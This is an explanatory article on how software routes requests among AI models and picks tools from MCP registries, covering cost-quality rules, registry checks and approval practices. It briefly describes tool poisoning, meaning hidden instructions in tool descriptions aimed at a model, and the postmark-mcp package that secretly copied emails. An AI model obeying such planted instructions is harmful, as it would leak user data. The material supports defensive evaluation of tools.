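# Automated selection of AI models and tools: routers, registries and audit trails

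## How software came to choose models and tools

In automated selection of AI models and tools, software decides, while an application runs, which AI model answers a request, which helper takes on part of a task and which outside function the application calls. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), programs that take in text and produce text, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rent out over the internet. In the simplest application, a developer writes one model's name into the code, and every request goes to that model, whether the user wants a date reformatted or a contract explained. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) claims that most systems in production still work this way, though it gives no count. But a growing number of applications leave the choice to other software, of which there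 are now several kinds.

### Routers, orchestrators, tools and registries

A router is software that selects which model handles a request. It might send a translation to a small model and a question about tax law to a large one. Routing is hard because the choice is usually made before any model has answered. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes routing from grading a finished answer, since a router has only the question as input.

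A router is easy to confuse with two other mechanisms. A load balancer also spreads requests over several machines, but those machines are more or less interchangeable and the aim is to keep traffic moving, whereas a router chooses among models that differ in ability, price and ways of failing. Some language models also contain a "routing" step, which sends each fragment of text through only some parts of the network. That step happens inside a single model and is hidden from the application.

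A gateway, such as OpenRouter, is a service between an application and several model providers. It forwards requests and may contain a router. According to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a column for software engineers, OpenRouter's automatic mode analyses the prompt and uses Not Diamond, another company's product, to select a model.

An orchestrator is a model or program that splits a task and assigns the parts to other models, sub-agents or tools. A sub-agent is a model instance that carries out one of those parts. For example, an orchestrator asked to compare ten contracts might give each one to a different sub-agent and then merge the results.

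A tool is an outside function that a model can call, such as one that sends an email. The model only produces text; the application interprets that text as a call and runs the function. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, each tool has a name, a description of what it does and a parameter schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs it accepts. These details and the name of the server that offers the tool make up the listing that the model is given when it chooses a tool.

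The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released by Anthropic in November 2024, is an open standard that applications use to connect models to tools offered by independent servers. For example, an assistant can use it to read its user's Google Calendar. Before MCP, every new data source needed its own custom connection, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. A common standard saves that work, but it also gives developers less control over what the model can access. The specification allows a server to change its set of tools over time, so an application can gain tools that its developers didn't anticipate.

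A registry is a directory where providers list tools, servers or agents so that software can find them. The official MCP Registry, which opened in preview on 8 September 2025, holds descriptions and addresses but no program code. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the entry for a weather server points to a package on npm, a public store of software packages.

### Four decisions

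Selecting a model or tool involves four decisions, and a different person or program can make each one. The first is which components to admit to the candidate pool, the set from which the software may choose. The second is what scores to give the candidates on quality, price, speed, popularity or other criteria. The third is which candidate to pick for the current request. The fourth is whether the application actually sends the request to the chosen model or runs the chosen tool.

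A developer who fixed one model in code made all four decisions. The developer admitted candidates by looking over what providers offered, scored them informally by reading benchmark tables or trying a few prompts, and picked one model for every future request. By writing the call into the program with no check in front of it, the developer also decided that the application would always carry out that choice. A colleague who wanted to know why a customer's question had gone to a certain model could look up who had written that line and ask them.

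*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an early research system that divided model selection into separate steps. It used ChatGPT as a planner for models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. ChatGPT first turned a user's request into a list of tasks, each with a type such as object detection. For each task, the system filtered the hosted models by type, ranked the remaining models by number of downloads and put the top few, with their descriptions, into ChatGPT's prompt. ChatGPT returned the identifier of one model and a reason for the choice, and the system ran that model automatically.

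Shen and colleagues' system filtered candidate models by task type and ranked them by download count. A language model then chose one, and the system ran it without a person approving the choice. The ranking also shortened the list to fit in the prompt, so a good model with few downloads was cut before the language model could consider its description. Shen and colleagues justify the ranking by saying they think downloads reflect popularity and quality "to some extent".

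The fourth decision is close to a formality when the pick is a model for a harmless question, since a bad choice only wastes a few cents and produces a poor answer. It matters more when the pick is a tool that sends an email or changes a database. The MCP specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the language model can find and call them by itself. It also recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. The protocol does not prescribe how users and tools interact, so whoever builds the application decides whether a person ever sees the call.

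### Why anyone wants a router

Software came to choose between models mainly because of price. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text usually no longer than a word, and the price per token varies widely between models. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared twelve commercial models in March 2023 and found that their fees differed by up to two orders of magnitude. A year later, Ong and colleagues cited a price of $75 for a million tokens of output from Claude 3 Opus and $1.25 from Claude 3 Haiku, a factor of 60 between two models from the same company. According to Gergely, a state-of-the-art model in mid-2026 usually costs 10 to 20 times as much as a cheap, average one. These figures compare different pairs of models, so they do not show that the gap is closing.

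The price gap adds up at high volume. Chen and colleagues give the example of a small business with 15,000 customers who each ask three questions twice a week. That makes 360,000 requests a month, which would have cost about $21,200 at GPT-4's prices at the time.

Elbakoury and colleagues argue that small and mid-size models match the expensive ones on classification, extraction, short questions and other routine work, and fall behind mostly on long reasoning, ambiguous requests and specialist subjects. If most requests are routine, most of the money spent on the top model is wasted. Chen and colleagues found that a cheaper model can also be right where the top model is wrong. They used a set of financial headlines, where the task was to tell which way the gold price was moving. On about 6 percent of the items, GPT-4 was wrong and a much cheaper model was right. Software that chooses well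 between models could therefore be more accurate than the best single model, as well as cheaper.

How much routing saves in practice is uncertain. *FrugalGPT* reports a 98 percent cut in cost in its best case, on those same headlines. Ong and colleagues report savings of somewhat more than half on public benchmarks. The vendors in Gergely's survey, who have an incentive to overstate savings, claim 20 to 25 percent (Factory) and around 30 percent (Not Diamond) for programming work. Elbakoury and colleagues give a tenfold reduction, but say that it comes from a worked example with a hypothetical price list.

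The saving also doesn't always reach the customer. The code editor Cursor charges a fixed price for its automatic mode and keeps the difference.

### From research prototypes to default settings

HuggingGPT appeared in March 2023 and *FrugalGPT* two months later, and later systems repeatedly used their two approaches. In HuggingGPT, a language model chooses other models by reading their descriptions. *FrugalGPT* introduced a cascade for LLMs, which tries a cheap model first and passes the request on if the answer fails a check. In a test on news headlines about gold, the cascade began with GPT-J, a small model. A second, even smaller model read the question and answer and scored the answer's reliability from 0 to 1. The cascade accepted the answer if the score was above 0.96. Otherwise, it sent the request to J1-L, a mid-priced model whose answer needed a score of only 0.37. If that answer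 also failed, the request went to GPT-4. With a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, the cascade was 1.5 percent more accurate than GPT-4 alone.

Each failed attempt at a hard request makes a cascade slower and more expensive. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes cascades as ill-suited to strict budgets because small models often fail on complex tasks, and each failure triggers a full run of the large model.

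In 2024, researchers turned to routers that learn to predict the right model and call only that one. Ong and colleagues trained theirs mainly on about 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The router estimates from a question's wording how likely the stronger model is to win the vote, and calls that model only if the estimate reaches a threshold that the operator sets. The trained routers also worked with pairs of models that had not been used in training.

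A group at IBM Research trained a router on published benchmark results instead of votes. The group's paper, *An air traffic controller for LLMs*, reports that the router, choosing among eleven models, did slightly better than GPT-4, the best of them, and saved five cents per query. It also notes that, as with any predictor, accuracy may drop when a question looks nothing like the training data.

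Routing then reached the general public. By mid-2025 a paying ChatGPT user had seven models to choose from, with names like o4-mini and o4-mini-high, and many users found it difficult to choose the right one, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tests router that automatically selects ChatGPT model*. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced the list with GPT-5, which combined several models and a router under one name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) lists four factors the router used to choose a model: the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on measured correctness and on users' behaviour, including when they switched models by hand. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of the model took over, regardless of the question. Paying users could still select the slower reasoning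 model themselves, but OpenAI faced a backlash, which Fortune (2025) covered within the week.

HuggingChat Omni, which Hugging Face launched that October, works differently. The Decoder's *Hugging Face launches Omni Chat, an AI router for open source models* describes a system that selects the fastest, cheapest or most suitable of more than 100 models. The launch post, which a Hugging Face team member signed as victor, describes a simpler mechanism. People write a table of routes, such as translation or code generation, and give each route a description, a preferred model and some fallbacks in case that model is unavailable. A small model called Arch-Router then reads the conversation and picks the route, so the software identifies the kind of request and people have already decided which model suits it.

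In 2026 automatic selection spread through programmers' tools. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, shows how the selection rules can change while the setting keeps its name. Its "Auto" setting began as a preview in September 2025 and chose models by availability, meaning which ones had spare capacity. It still did so when GitHub (2025) released it to all plans in December. GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026) announced task-based selection for that editor in May 2026. By July, Auto in the command-line version also assessed each task on factors such as reasoning, code complexity and the difficulty of diagnosing a bug. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* lists task-based selection for VS Code but only availability-based selection for JetBrains, Eclipse and Xcode, so two colleagues using Auto in different editors could be working under different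 rules. Both can see which model produced each response, and their administrator's policies limit which models Auto can choose.

In a survey from the same months, Gergely counted half a dozen specialised routing products and five gateways with some routing built in. He expects nearly every AI vendor to offer the feature, though the few developers he asked about Copilot's version had little good to say about it. Matan Grinberg, a co-founder of Factory, which sells a router, told him that demand was "off the charts". Grinberg guessed that openly available models are good enough for around 60 percent of coding work, measured by spending on tokens.

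### An insurer's claims assistant

The following example, including its figures, is invented to illustrate the four decisions. An insurer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about their claims. These range from trivial questions, such as whether a form has arrived, to harder ones, such as whether a policy covers a leak that began before the customer moved in. The insurer has admitted three models, and for each it has a price per request and a predicted quality from 0 to 1.

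| Model | Price per request | Predicted quality | Cost of 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $0.05 | 0.92 | $500 |
| Middle | $0.01 | 0.85 | $100 |
| Cheap | $0.002 | 0.70 | $20 |

The strong model costs 25 times as much as the cheap one. Moving from the cheap model to the middle one adds 0.15 in quality for 0.8 cents more per request. Moving from the middle model to the strong one adds only 0.07 for another 4 cents, so each point of quality costs more than ten times as much. Whether the strong model is worth the extra money depends on how much a wrong answer about a leak costs the insurer, which price lists don't show.

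The invented assistant must also send customers written confirmations. Its models can draft an email but cannot send one, so it needs an email tool, and the insurer wants the software to find one in a registry. The same four decisions arise again, with more at stake because nobody can recall an email sent to the wrong customer. The assistant would probably not search the official MCP Registry itself. The registry's maintainers intend it mainly for marketplaces and other registries, which copy its entries and may add ratings or checks. Companies with strict security requirements can keep a private registry on the same pattern. But wherever the assistant finds the copied description of an email tool, that description starts as what Model Context Protocol (2025) calls "self-reported information", written by the people who offer the tool.

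## Admitting models and tools: what registries check

The invented insurer's assistant can choose an email tool only after someone has added one to its candidate pool. That person could look for candidates in the official MCP Registry or in one of the many directories that copy from it. How useful an entry is depends on how it got in. Suppose a small software company, also invented, has written an MCP server that sends emails. The company owns the domain example.com and wants to publish its server under the name com.example/mailer.

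### From a file to a published entry

The company's developers first write a file called server.json. According to the Model Context Protocol overview of the registry, this file gives the server's unique name, its location, instructions for running it and a description. The location is either a package on npm or a similar store, or the web address of a server that the company runs itself. In *The MCP Registry Is the New App Store for Legal AI*, the legal data seller Vaquill goes through its own live entry field by field. The description is limited to 100 characters. The entry can link to the source code, and it states which credentials the user's software must send, but it has no field for a price or for measured performance.

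The entry also leaves out the tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 72,606 version records in the registry in August 2026 and found no tool definitions in them, because the file format has no place for any. The server supplies the list of tools that the model reads, and does so only when an application connects to it. Someone at the insurer who has read only the registry entry therefore hasn't seen the text the model will use to choose a tool.

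Next, the developers have to prove that the name is theirs, using one of the methods in the Model Context Protocol guide to authentication. For a name based on a domain, they generate a pair of cryptographic keys, one secret and one public. They put the public key in the domain's DNS settings, which only someone in control of the domain can edit, or in a file at a fixed address on its website. The publishing program signs its login with the secret key, and the registry checks the signature against the public one. A publisher without a domain can log in through GitHub and receives names that begin with "io.github" and the account name. To publish under an organisation's name, the person must be an owner of that organisation on GitHub, because otherwise any member could overwrite its servers. According to Vaquill, the registry also checks that an npm package contains the server's name, so that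 the package and the registry entry refer to each other.

These checks show that whoever published a version controlled the account or domain at the time, but not that the company is reputable or even that its server sends emails. Vaquill points out that anyone can open a GitHub organisation with a name close to a known vendor's. Domains can also change hands. Vaquill could not confirm that the registry ever repeats the check, so it advises care with old entries under domain names.

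According to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, once the entry is public, its developers cannot withdraw the server and can correct a mistake only by submitting a new version. Other directories fetch new entries through the registry's programming interface, which the maintainers expect them to do about once an hour, so the invented company's mailer may soon appear in marketplaces its developers have never visited.

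### What the maintainers remove

Under the Model Context Protocol moderation policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. Spam includes the same server under several names and servers that only return fixed marketing text. The maintainers do not remove buggy or low-quality servers, servers with security vulnerabilities, servers that duplicate others, or adult content. They have little capacity for active moderation and advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

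Vulnerable servers stay listed because the registry holds no code, and its maintainers leave code scanning to package stores, such as npm and Docker Hub, and to the directories that copy its entries. The Model Context Protocol charter for the group that runs the registry also puts ranking servers, or choosing between them for users, outside the group's scope, so others have to judge quality.

Package stores can scan only what they store, so they miss the many servers that run on their owners' machines and have no package. These servers made up half of the registry on 22 August 2026, according to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026). Only the downstream directories can scan them, and those directories cannot read code that the owner keeps private.

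Publishers also accept Model Context Protocol's terms of service, which forbid malware and false claims of affiliation with another company. The maintainers can cite these terms to remove a server later, but the terms do not stop a dishonest publisher from registering one.

When the maintainers remove a server, they set its status to "deleted", but its record usually stays readable through the programming interface. They erase the record only in extreme cases, for instance when the text is unlawful. The Model Context Protocol guide for directories that copy the registry recommends that they keep each server's status up to date and notes that they may prefer to drop deleted servers. Since this is only a recommendation, a marketplace that copied an entry once and never refreshed it could keep offering malware that the registry had already marked as deleted.

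### How much of the registry works

More than a year after its launch, the registry is still a preview, and its documentation warned of possible data resets when Vaquill checked it on 12 October 2026. But the registry has grown quickly. Afsar counted 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, an increase of about 195 a day. Kraishan's count for August is 21,643. The difference is less than two weeks' growth at that rate, so the two August counts may come from different days.

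Afsar also tested how many of these servers run by launching a random sample of 400 once each, without supplying credentials or repairing anything. The sample came from 7,258 servers that the registry marked as active and that users install from npm on their own computers. Only 195 completed the handshake, the first exchange of messages between an application and a server. Another 53 needed credentials, 2 had no available package, and the remaining 150 failed.

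Those 150 failures are hard to reconcile with a policy of removing servers that do not function. Afsar tried each server only once, so some of the failures were probably temporary. But even if a third of those servers had worked on a second attempt, a quarter of the sample would still have failed. The maintainers evidently do not check for broken servers. When Afsar ran the same test on 24 hand-picked, well-known servers, 16 completed the handshake. That sample is small, but the result suggests that developers who have used only popular servers will overestimate how reliable the rest are.

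A server that starts may still be unsafe. Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 servers for 31 patterns that indicate a weakness, and flagged at least one serious weakness in 11.1 percent of them. Pattern searches raise many false alarms, so Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand and judged 56 percent genuine. Correcting for the error rate of each type of finding reduced the estimated share of servers with a serious weakness to about 7.6 percent. Most of these servers accept connections from the network without proper restrictions, such as a login.

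Kraishan found no case of tool poisoning, an attack in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model. This is mildly reassuring, since tool poisoning is the most discussed attack on MCP. But the search covered only wordings like those in published attacks, so it would have missed a disguised instruction.

### Other directories of tools, agents and models

The official registry is one of many directories of MCP servers. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) draws on 17 marketplaces, ranging from about 1,000 entries at Tencent to about 45,000 at Baidu's MCP World. Some of them include assessments that the official registry does not provide.

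According to Vaquill, GitHub announced in September 2025 that servers from the official registry would appear automatically in its own directory, sorted by activity and by popularity, measured in stars (a kind of bookmark that users give to projects). But GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers to request inclusion by email, so the process may be less automatic than the announcement implied.

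Stars are a poor guide to safety. Kraishan found essentially no correlation between a server's stars and the number of weaknesses in its code. Scanners tend to find more weaknesses in larger programs, and after Kraishan adjusted for the size and age of the code, popular servers had fewer weaknesses. But sorting a directory by stars doesn't adjust for either.

Anthropic keeps a more selective directory. Its terms require publishers to maintain Anthropic's quality and security standards and to investigate reports of vulnerabilities, and they allow Anthropic to remove a server at any time for any reason. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, writes part of each entry itself. It says it lists every tool on a server, notes whether the server requires a login, assigns a grade, checks npm for new versions every ten minutes and keeps a history of changes. The official registry cannot offer such a history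 because it has never stored the tools.

Agent directories also start from self-description. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, an open standard that Google introduced in 2025, an agent's operator publishes an agent card, a file that lists the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The operator can sign the card, which lets others confirm who issued it but not how well the agent performs the listed skills. The standard card has no field for price or success rate, so an orchestrator that picks a sub-agent by its card is relying on the operator's own description.

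Model catalogues give better information about price. A gateway such as OpenRouter has to state what each model costs, and it can measure how fast each provider responds. A customer still has to trust that the gateway serves the model it names. The invented insurer also can't learn from response times which model will answer its customers correctly.

### Approved lists

An organisation that doesn't want its software to choose from 24,000 servers can keep a private registry. The specification for the Model Context Protocol registry's interface is open source, so anyone can build a compatible registry, and applications that can read one can read another. According to Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server*, an organisation can use its own registry to offer only the servers it has approved, add internal servers that it never publishes, and attach usage figures or security audits.

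A registry's list restricts developers only if an application enforces it. According to *Model Context Protocol Registry*, an article on a personal website, GitHub Copilot has a setting that lets an organisation choose a registry and limit its developers to the servers listed there.

Approving whole servers can be too coarse. Among the servers that ran in Afsar's sample, the median offered 8 tools and the largest offered 300. A server that the invented insurer approves for sending emails might also be able to delete emails or forward a whole mailbox. According to AI Central's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production*, Salesforce's system for building agents lets administrators control individual tools as well as servers.

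Somebody then has to decide which tools are safe. MCP lets a server give its tools labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but 59 percent of the tools in Afsar's sample had no such label. Servers labelled either all of their tools or none, so whether a tool has a label depends more on its developers' habits than on its risk. The labels are also the developers' own claims. A dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, and an administrator who relies on labels alone will admit it.

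Doerrfeld (2026) argues in *MCP Registry vs. MCP Gateway* that a registry is typically a static catalogue, which helps software find servers but does not control who may use which tool. Controlling access requires a gateway that every call must pass through. Doerrfeld was writing for Zuplo, which sells a gateway, but the argument holds because a registry has no effect on an application that doesn't consult it. If the insurer's network allows connections to any address, a developer can connect the assistant to an unapproved server by typing in its address.

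A gateway can also keep the list accurate. *An MCP Server Registry Built Into Your Gateway* (nate, 2026) describes how Zuplo's product generates its registry from the connections the gateway currently forwards. When an administrator removes a connection, the server disappears from the list at the next request. A listing does not grant access to a server, because every call must still pass the gateway's login and other rules.

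### Servers that change after approval

An approval applies to a server as it was when reviewed, but the server can change afterwards. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. In 40.6 percent of them, at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or the destination changed while the name and other identifiers stayed the same. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it counts every rewritten description as a silent change. Descriptions had been rewritten at some point for 36.4 percent of the servers, perhaps often just to improve the wording. Afsar cites a study by Bharti, who followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6 percent had their descriptions rewritten.

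A smaller but more worrying group of 370 servers in Kraishan's data moved to a different host under an unchanged name, so software following the name would start sending its data to another machine. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine and does not claim that any was malicious. But neither the registry nor an application can distinguish a company that has switched hosting providers from a thief who has taken over its account. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code. Kraishan suggests that careless development explains both. If so, frequent silent changes are a warning sign visible without reading any code.

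Some changes leave no trace in a registry. The owner of a hosted server can replace the program behind an address without publishing a new version. Even a package that users install themselves can behave differently under the same version number, because it usually relies on other packages that have since changed. *ProbeID* (2026) reports a test in which researchers sent harmless requests to 16 real servers, then later reinstalled the same recorded versions, repeated the requests and got different answers. They had not saved a copy of everything installed the first time, so they could not tell which version had been replaced.

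In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported a case involving the kind of tool the invented insurer wants. The npm package postmark-mcp let an assistant send emails through a service called Postmark, which had no connection to the package. The first fifteen versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address controlled by the package's author. Koi's monitoring software flagged the change in behaviour about a week after that version came out. The author then deleted the package from npm, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

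Proof of namespace ownership would have given only partial protection here. In the official registry, an impostor could not have published under Postmark's domain, but could have used a personal GitHub account and put "postmark" in the second half of the name. A review of the tool's description would have found nothing wrong, because the description was accurate but incomplete. Anyone who tested one of the first fifteen versions would also have approved it.

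Other hidden behaviour is less harmful but still matters when choosing tools. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for paid advertising in MCP servers. They connected to 101,363 servers that required no login and found evidence of ads in 579, or 0.57 percent. They received actual ads from 226 of these servers. Most were links that earn the server's operator a commission. Only 9.3 percent of the ads were explicitly labelled, for example as "sponsored", and about two thirds of the links hid their destination.

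Ads are therefore rare, at least on servers that anyone can query. Pouryousef and colleagues could not test the addresses that denied them access, which outnumbered those that let them in, and they describe their figures as a lower bound. The official registry's rule against spam would not exclude most of the servers with ads. It covers servers that only return marketing text, and a working shopping tool that earns commission on its results also does what its entry describes.

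### The checks that remain

The invented insurer now has com.example/mailer on its shortlist and should first confirm that this is the right server. Vaquill recommends copying the exact name from the vendor's website rather than picking it from search results, because of look-alike names. The registry's search is little help, since it matches only the text of a server's name. When Vaquill searched for "legal", it got 65 servers, none of them its own.

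The insurer then needs to know where its customers' data will go. The entry shows which address the assistant will connect to and which credentials it must send. The entry does not show which country the server runs in, what the server records or how long it keeps those records, so the insurer has to ask the vendor, preferably in writing.

Before approving anything, the insurer's staff should connect to the server from a test system and save the complete list of tools, with their descriptions and parameter schemas. There may be no public record of these, and without a copy nobody can detect later changes. Kraishan also recommends that applications store the server's host and a digital fingerprint of the package, and alert the user when either changes. If the host changes, the application should ask for consent again.

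If the source code is available, a scanner can search it for weaknesses, but a person has to check the warnings. In Kraishan's hand-checked sample, 93 percent of the warnings about unpinned dependencies, meaning packages the code relies on without specifying an exact version, were correct. Only 17 percent of the warnings about command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the machine, were correct. An insurer that rejected every server with a command injection warning would mostly be rejecting servers over false warnings.

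The next step is a trial run. With postmark-mcp, test emails that staff sent to themselves would have arrived looking normal, because recipients cannot see hidden copies. To find the copies, staff would have had to check the mail service's own record of outgoing messages, and repeat the test with each new version. The insurer should therefore stay on the version it has tested, turn off automatic updates and treat every update as a new candidate. It cannot control the version of a hosted server, so it has to repeat the tests on a schedule.

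Finally, someone has to monitor the server's status in the official registry, because a "deleted" status may be the only public sign that the maintainers found malware. If the insurer uses a marketplace's copy of the registry, it should find out how often the marketplace updates that copy.

Much of this applies to models as well. A provider can change the model it serves under a given name, so the insurer should request a fixed version where the provider offers one and test again when the version changes. Prices come from the provider's list. The insurer has to estimate the quality of each of its three models by testing them on its own customers' questions, because no directory provides that prediction.

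## Setting the rule that trades quality against cost

The invented insurer has admitted three models and has a price and a predicted quality for each. It now needs a rule for choosing between them. The standard rule gives each model a score and picks the model with the highest one:

score = predicted quality − λ × cost

The operator sets λ (lambda), the amount of quality they will give up to save a dollar. In *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) prove that for any budget, some value of λ makes this rule give the highest average quality a router can achieve within that budget, provided that the predictions are right.

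### The rule applied to the claims assistant

With the insurer's prices and quality figures, the scores at four values of λ are as follows.

| λ per dollar | Strong | Middle | Cheap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.920 | 0.850 | 0.700 | Strong |
| 1 | 0.870 | 0.840 | 0.698 | Strong |
| 5 | 0.670 | 0.800 | 0.690 | Middle |
| 20 | −0.080 | 0.650 | 0.660 | Cheap |

The strong model scores 0.07 higher than the middle one and costs 4 cents more, so the rule picks it until λ reaches 0.07 / 0.04 = 1.75 per dollar. The middle model scores 0.15 higher than the cheap one and costs 0.8 cents more, so the rule picks it when λ is between 1.75 and 0.15 / 0.008 = 18.75. Above 18.75, the rule picks the cheap model.

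These values are easier to judge as money. If predicted quality is the chance of a correct answer, then 1/λ is how many dollars a correct answer is worth to the insurer. The rule selects the strong model if a correct answer is worth more than 57 cents, and the cheap model only if the answer is worth less than about 5 cents.

With fixed averages, the rule would pick the same model every time, and the insurer wouldn't need a router. A router helps because it makes a new prediction for each request. If a customer asks whether a form has arrived, the router might predict 0.99 for the strong model, 0.99 for the middle one and 0.985 for the cheap one. At λ = 1, the cheap model has the highest score, 0.983. For the question about the leak, the predictions might be 0.88, 0.70 and 0.45, and the strong model has the highest score, 0.83.

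An insurer that starts from a budget can choose λ to fit it. Dekoninck and colleagues do this by trying the rule on a set of test questions and adjusting λ until the average cost fits. Sometimes no single choice fits exactly. Suppose the insurer wants to spend 2 cents per request and has only the average quality figures. The middle model costs less than that and the strong one costs more. At λ = 1.75 the two tie, so the best rule picks between them at random, with a one in four chance of picking the strong model, and the average cost is exactly 2 cents. Two customers who ask the same question can then get different models by chance, which is awkward to explain to the one who got the worse answer.

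Errors in the predicted quality can lead the rule to choose the wrong model. At λ = 1 and with the average figures, the strong model leads by 0.03. If the router overrates the middle model by more than that, for instance by predicting 0.89 instead of 0.85, it picks the middle model. The insurer then saves 4 cents per request, but 7 more customers in 100 get a wrong answer. An error that raises every model's prediction by the same amount doesn't change the choice, because the choice depends only on the differences between models.

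Dekoninck and colleagues wrote in 2024 that cost is easier to estimate than quality. This holds less well for models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because the customer pays for the reasoning too. In the *Auto Routing Benchmark* by LiteLLM, a company that makes gateway software, one model's output cost a quarter as much per token as the top model's, but the model wrote so much reasoning that it ended up only 2.7 times cheaper.

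### How software predicts quality

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) sorts routers by when they decide, what information they use and how they compute the choice. There is some evidence that the information matters most. In *Agent-as-a-Router* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose among eight models for coding tasks, and the results improved by 15.3 percent when it was given each model's scores on each type of task. This suggests that even a capable model lacks reliable information about the strengths of other models.

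The simplest routers use hand-written rules. *Auto Router v2* (Dholakia, 2026) gives a sample configuration for LiteLLM's router with four tiers, from simple to reasoning, each containing one or more models. A message containing "hello" or "thanks" goes to the simple tier, and one containing "kubernetes", a system for running software on many machines, goes to the top tier. If a message matches several rules, the highest tier wins. If it matches none, a formula scores it on features such as its length and phrases like "what is".

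Such rules guess how hard a question is, not how well a particular model will answer it, because the person who filled the tiers has already decided which model is good enough for each. That makes the choice easy to explain. Dholakia points out that a fixed table lets an operator find out why an answer suddenly cost four times as much. But wording is a poor guide to difficulty. Under the rule about "thanks", a customer who writes "Thanks, but why did you reject my claim?" could be sent to the cheap model. In LiteLLM's own benchmark, its formula was close to useless for telling when a cheap model would be good enough.

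A router can instead look up how each model did on similar questions. It converts the new question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and finds the stored questions with the nearest embeddings. Each model's share of correct answers on those questions is the prediction. If the strong model got nine of the ten nearest questions right, the middle one seven and the cheap one four, the predictions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. According to Moslem and Kelleher, the router that IBM Research trained on benchmark results made its predictions this way.

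Ten neighbours give only a rough estimate. Even with a hundred, chance would often move a prediction of 0.85 by 0.03 or 0.04, which is as much as the strong model's lead at λ = 1. So the insurer would need many graded questions of each kind, and every model would have to answer all of them.

The insurer's own records are cheaper to use, but they contain only the answer from the model that handled each request. If the strong model had always received the hardest questions, its record would make it look worse than it is. Moslem and Kelleher describe statistical methods that correct for this bias.

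Another kind of router learns from people's votes. Ong and colleagues had tens of thousands of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, but each pair of models appeared in fewer than 0.1 percent of them on average. They therefore sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard position, then treated the top two tiers as one strong model and the third as one weak model. They discarded the answers and trained on only the questions and the winners. They also added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700.

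One of their routers uses matrix factorisation, a technique from film and shopping recommendations. It learns a list of numbers for each model and combines it with the question's embedding to score that model on that question. A formula then converts the gap between the strong and weak models' scores into the chance that the strong model wins the vote. A gap of 0 gives 50 percent and a gap of 1 gives 73 percent. The operator sets a threshold, α, and the router calls the strong model when that chance reaches α.

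Raising α saves money, as raising λ does, but α is harder to set. The insurer can't tell from a 73 percent chance of winning a vote whether the losing answer would be wrong or merely less pleasant to read. So it can't calculate α from its prices and the value of a correct answer, and has to try several thresholds on its own questions.

The last family, bandits, learns from the router's own results. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler learns only what the machine just played pays out, and a router gets an answer only from the model it picked. The router must therefore sometimes try a model that looks worse, in case its past results understate its quality. One way to do this is Thompson sampling, in which the router keeps a range of plausible quality values for each model, draws a value at random from each range and picks the model with the highest value. A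 model with few results has a wide range, so it is still picked occasionally. Its range narrows as results come in.

LiteLLM's *[BETA] Adaptive Router* documents a bandit in a commercial product. The router sorts requests into seven types, such as writing or factual lookup, and keeps a separate record of each model for each type. For about the first ten requests per model, it relies on quality tiers declared by the operator. After that, it learns from users' replies. A reply like "perfect, that worked. thanks!" counts in the model's favour. The router finds such replies by matching text patterns, which work best in English. No second model checks whether the answer was right.

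This is a poor signal for the insurer, because a customer who is wrongly told that the policy covers the leak will probably say thanks. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem for most of their tasks by running the code that the chosen model wrote and recording whether it works, but an answer about a leak can't be tested that way.

### Trying the cheap model first

The routers described so far choose a model before any answer is generated, whereas a cascade runs the cheap model first and uses the strong model only if the cheap answer fails a check. If the insurer uses a cascade and 70 percent of the cheap answers pass, the average request costs $0.002 + 0.3 × $0.05 = $0.017, about a third of the price of always using the strong model. This excludes the cost of the check. If the middle model grades every cheap answer for $0.01, the average rises to $0.027.

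The check will also let some wrong answers through. If it accepts 70 answers in 100 and a tenth of those are wrong, 7 requests in 100 fail without reaching the strong model. This assumes a fairly good check, since a cheap model with a quality of 0.70 gets 30 answers in 100 wrong and the check has caught 23 of them.

The cascade's value depends on how often the strong model gets the 30 requests passed on to it right. If it gets 92 percent of them right, its usual rate, the cascade fails on 9.4 requests in 100, compared with 8 for the strong model alone. At λ = 1 and with the 1-cent check, the cascade scores slightly higher, at 0.879 compared with 0.87 for the strong model. But the requests that a cheap model fails on tend to be the hard ones. If the strong model gets fewer than 89 percent of the 30 right, the insurer would do better to send every request straight to it.

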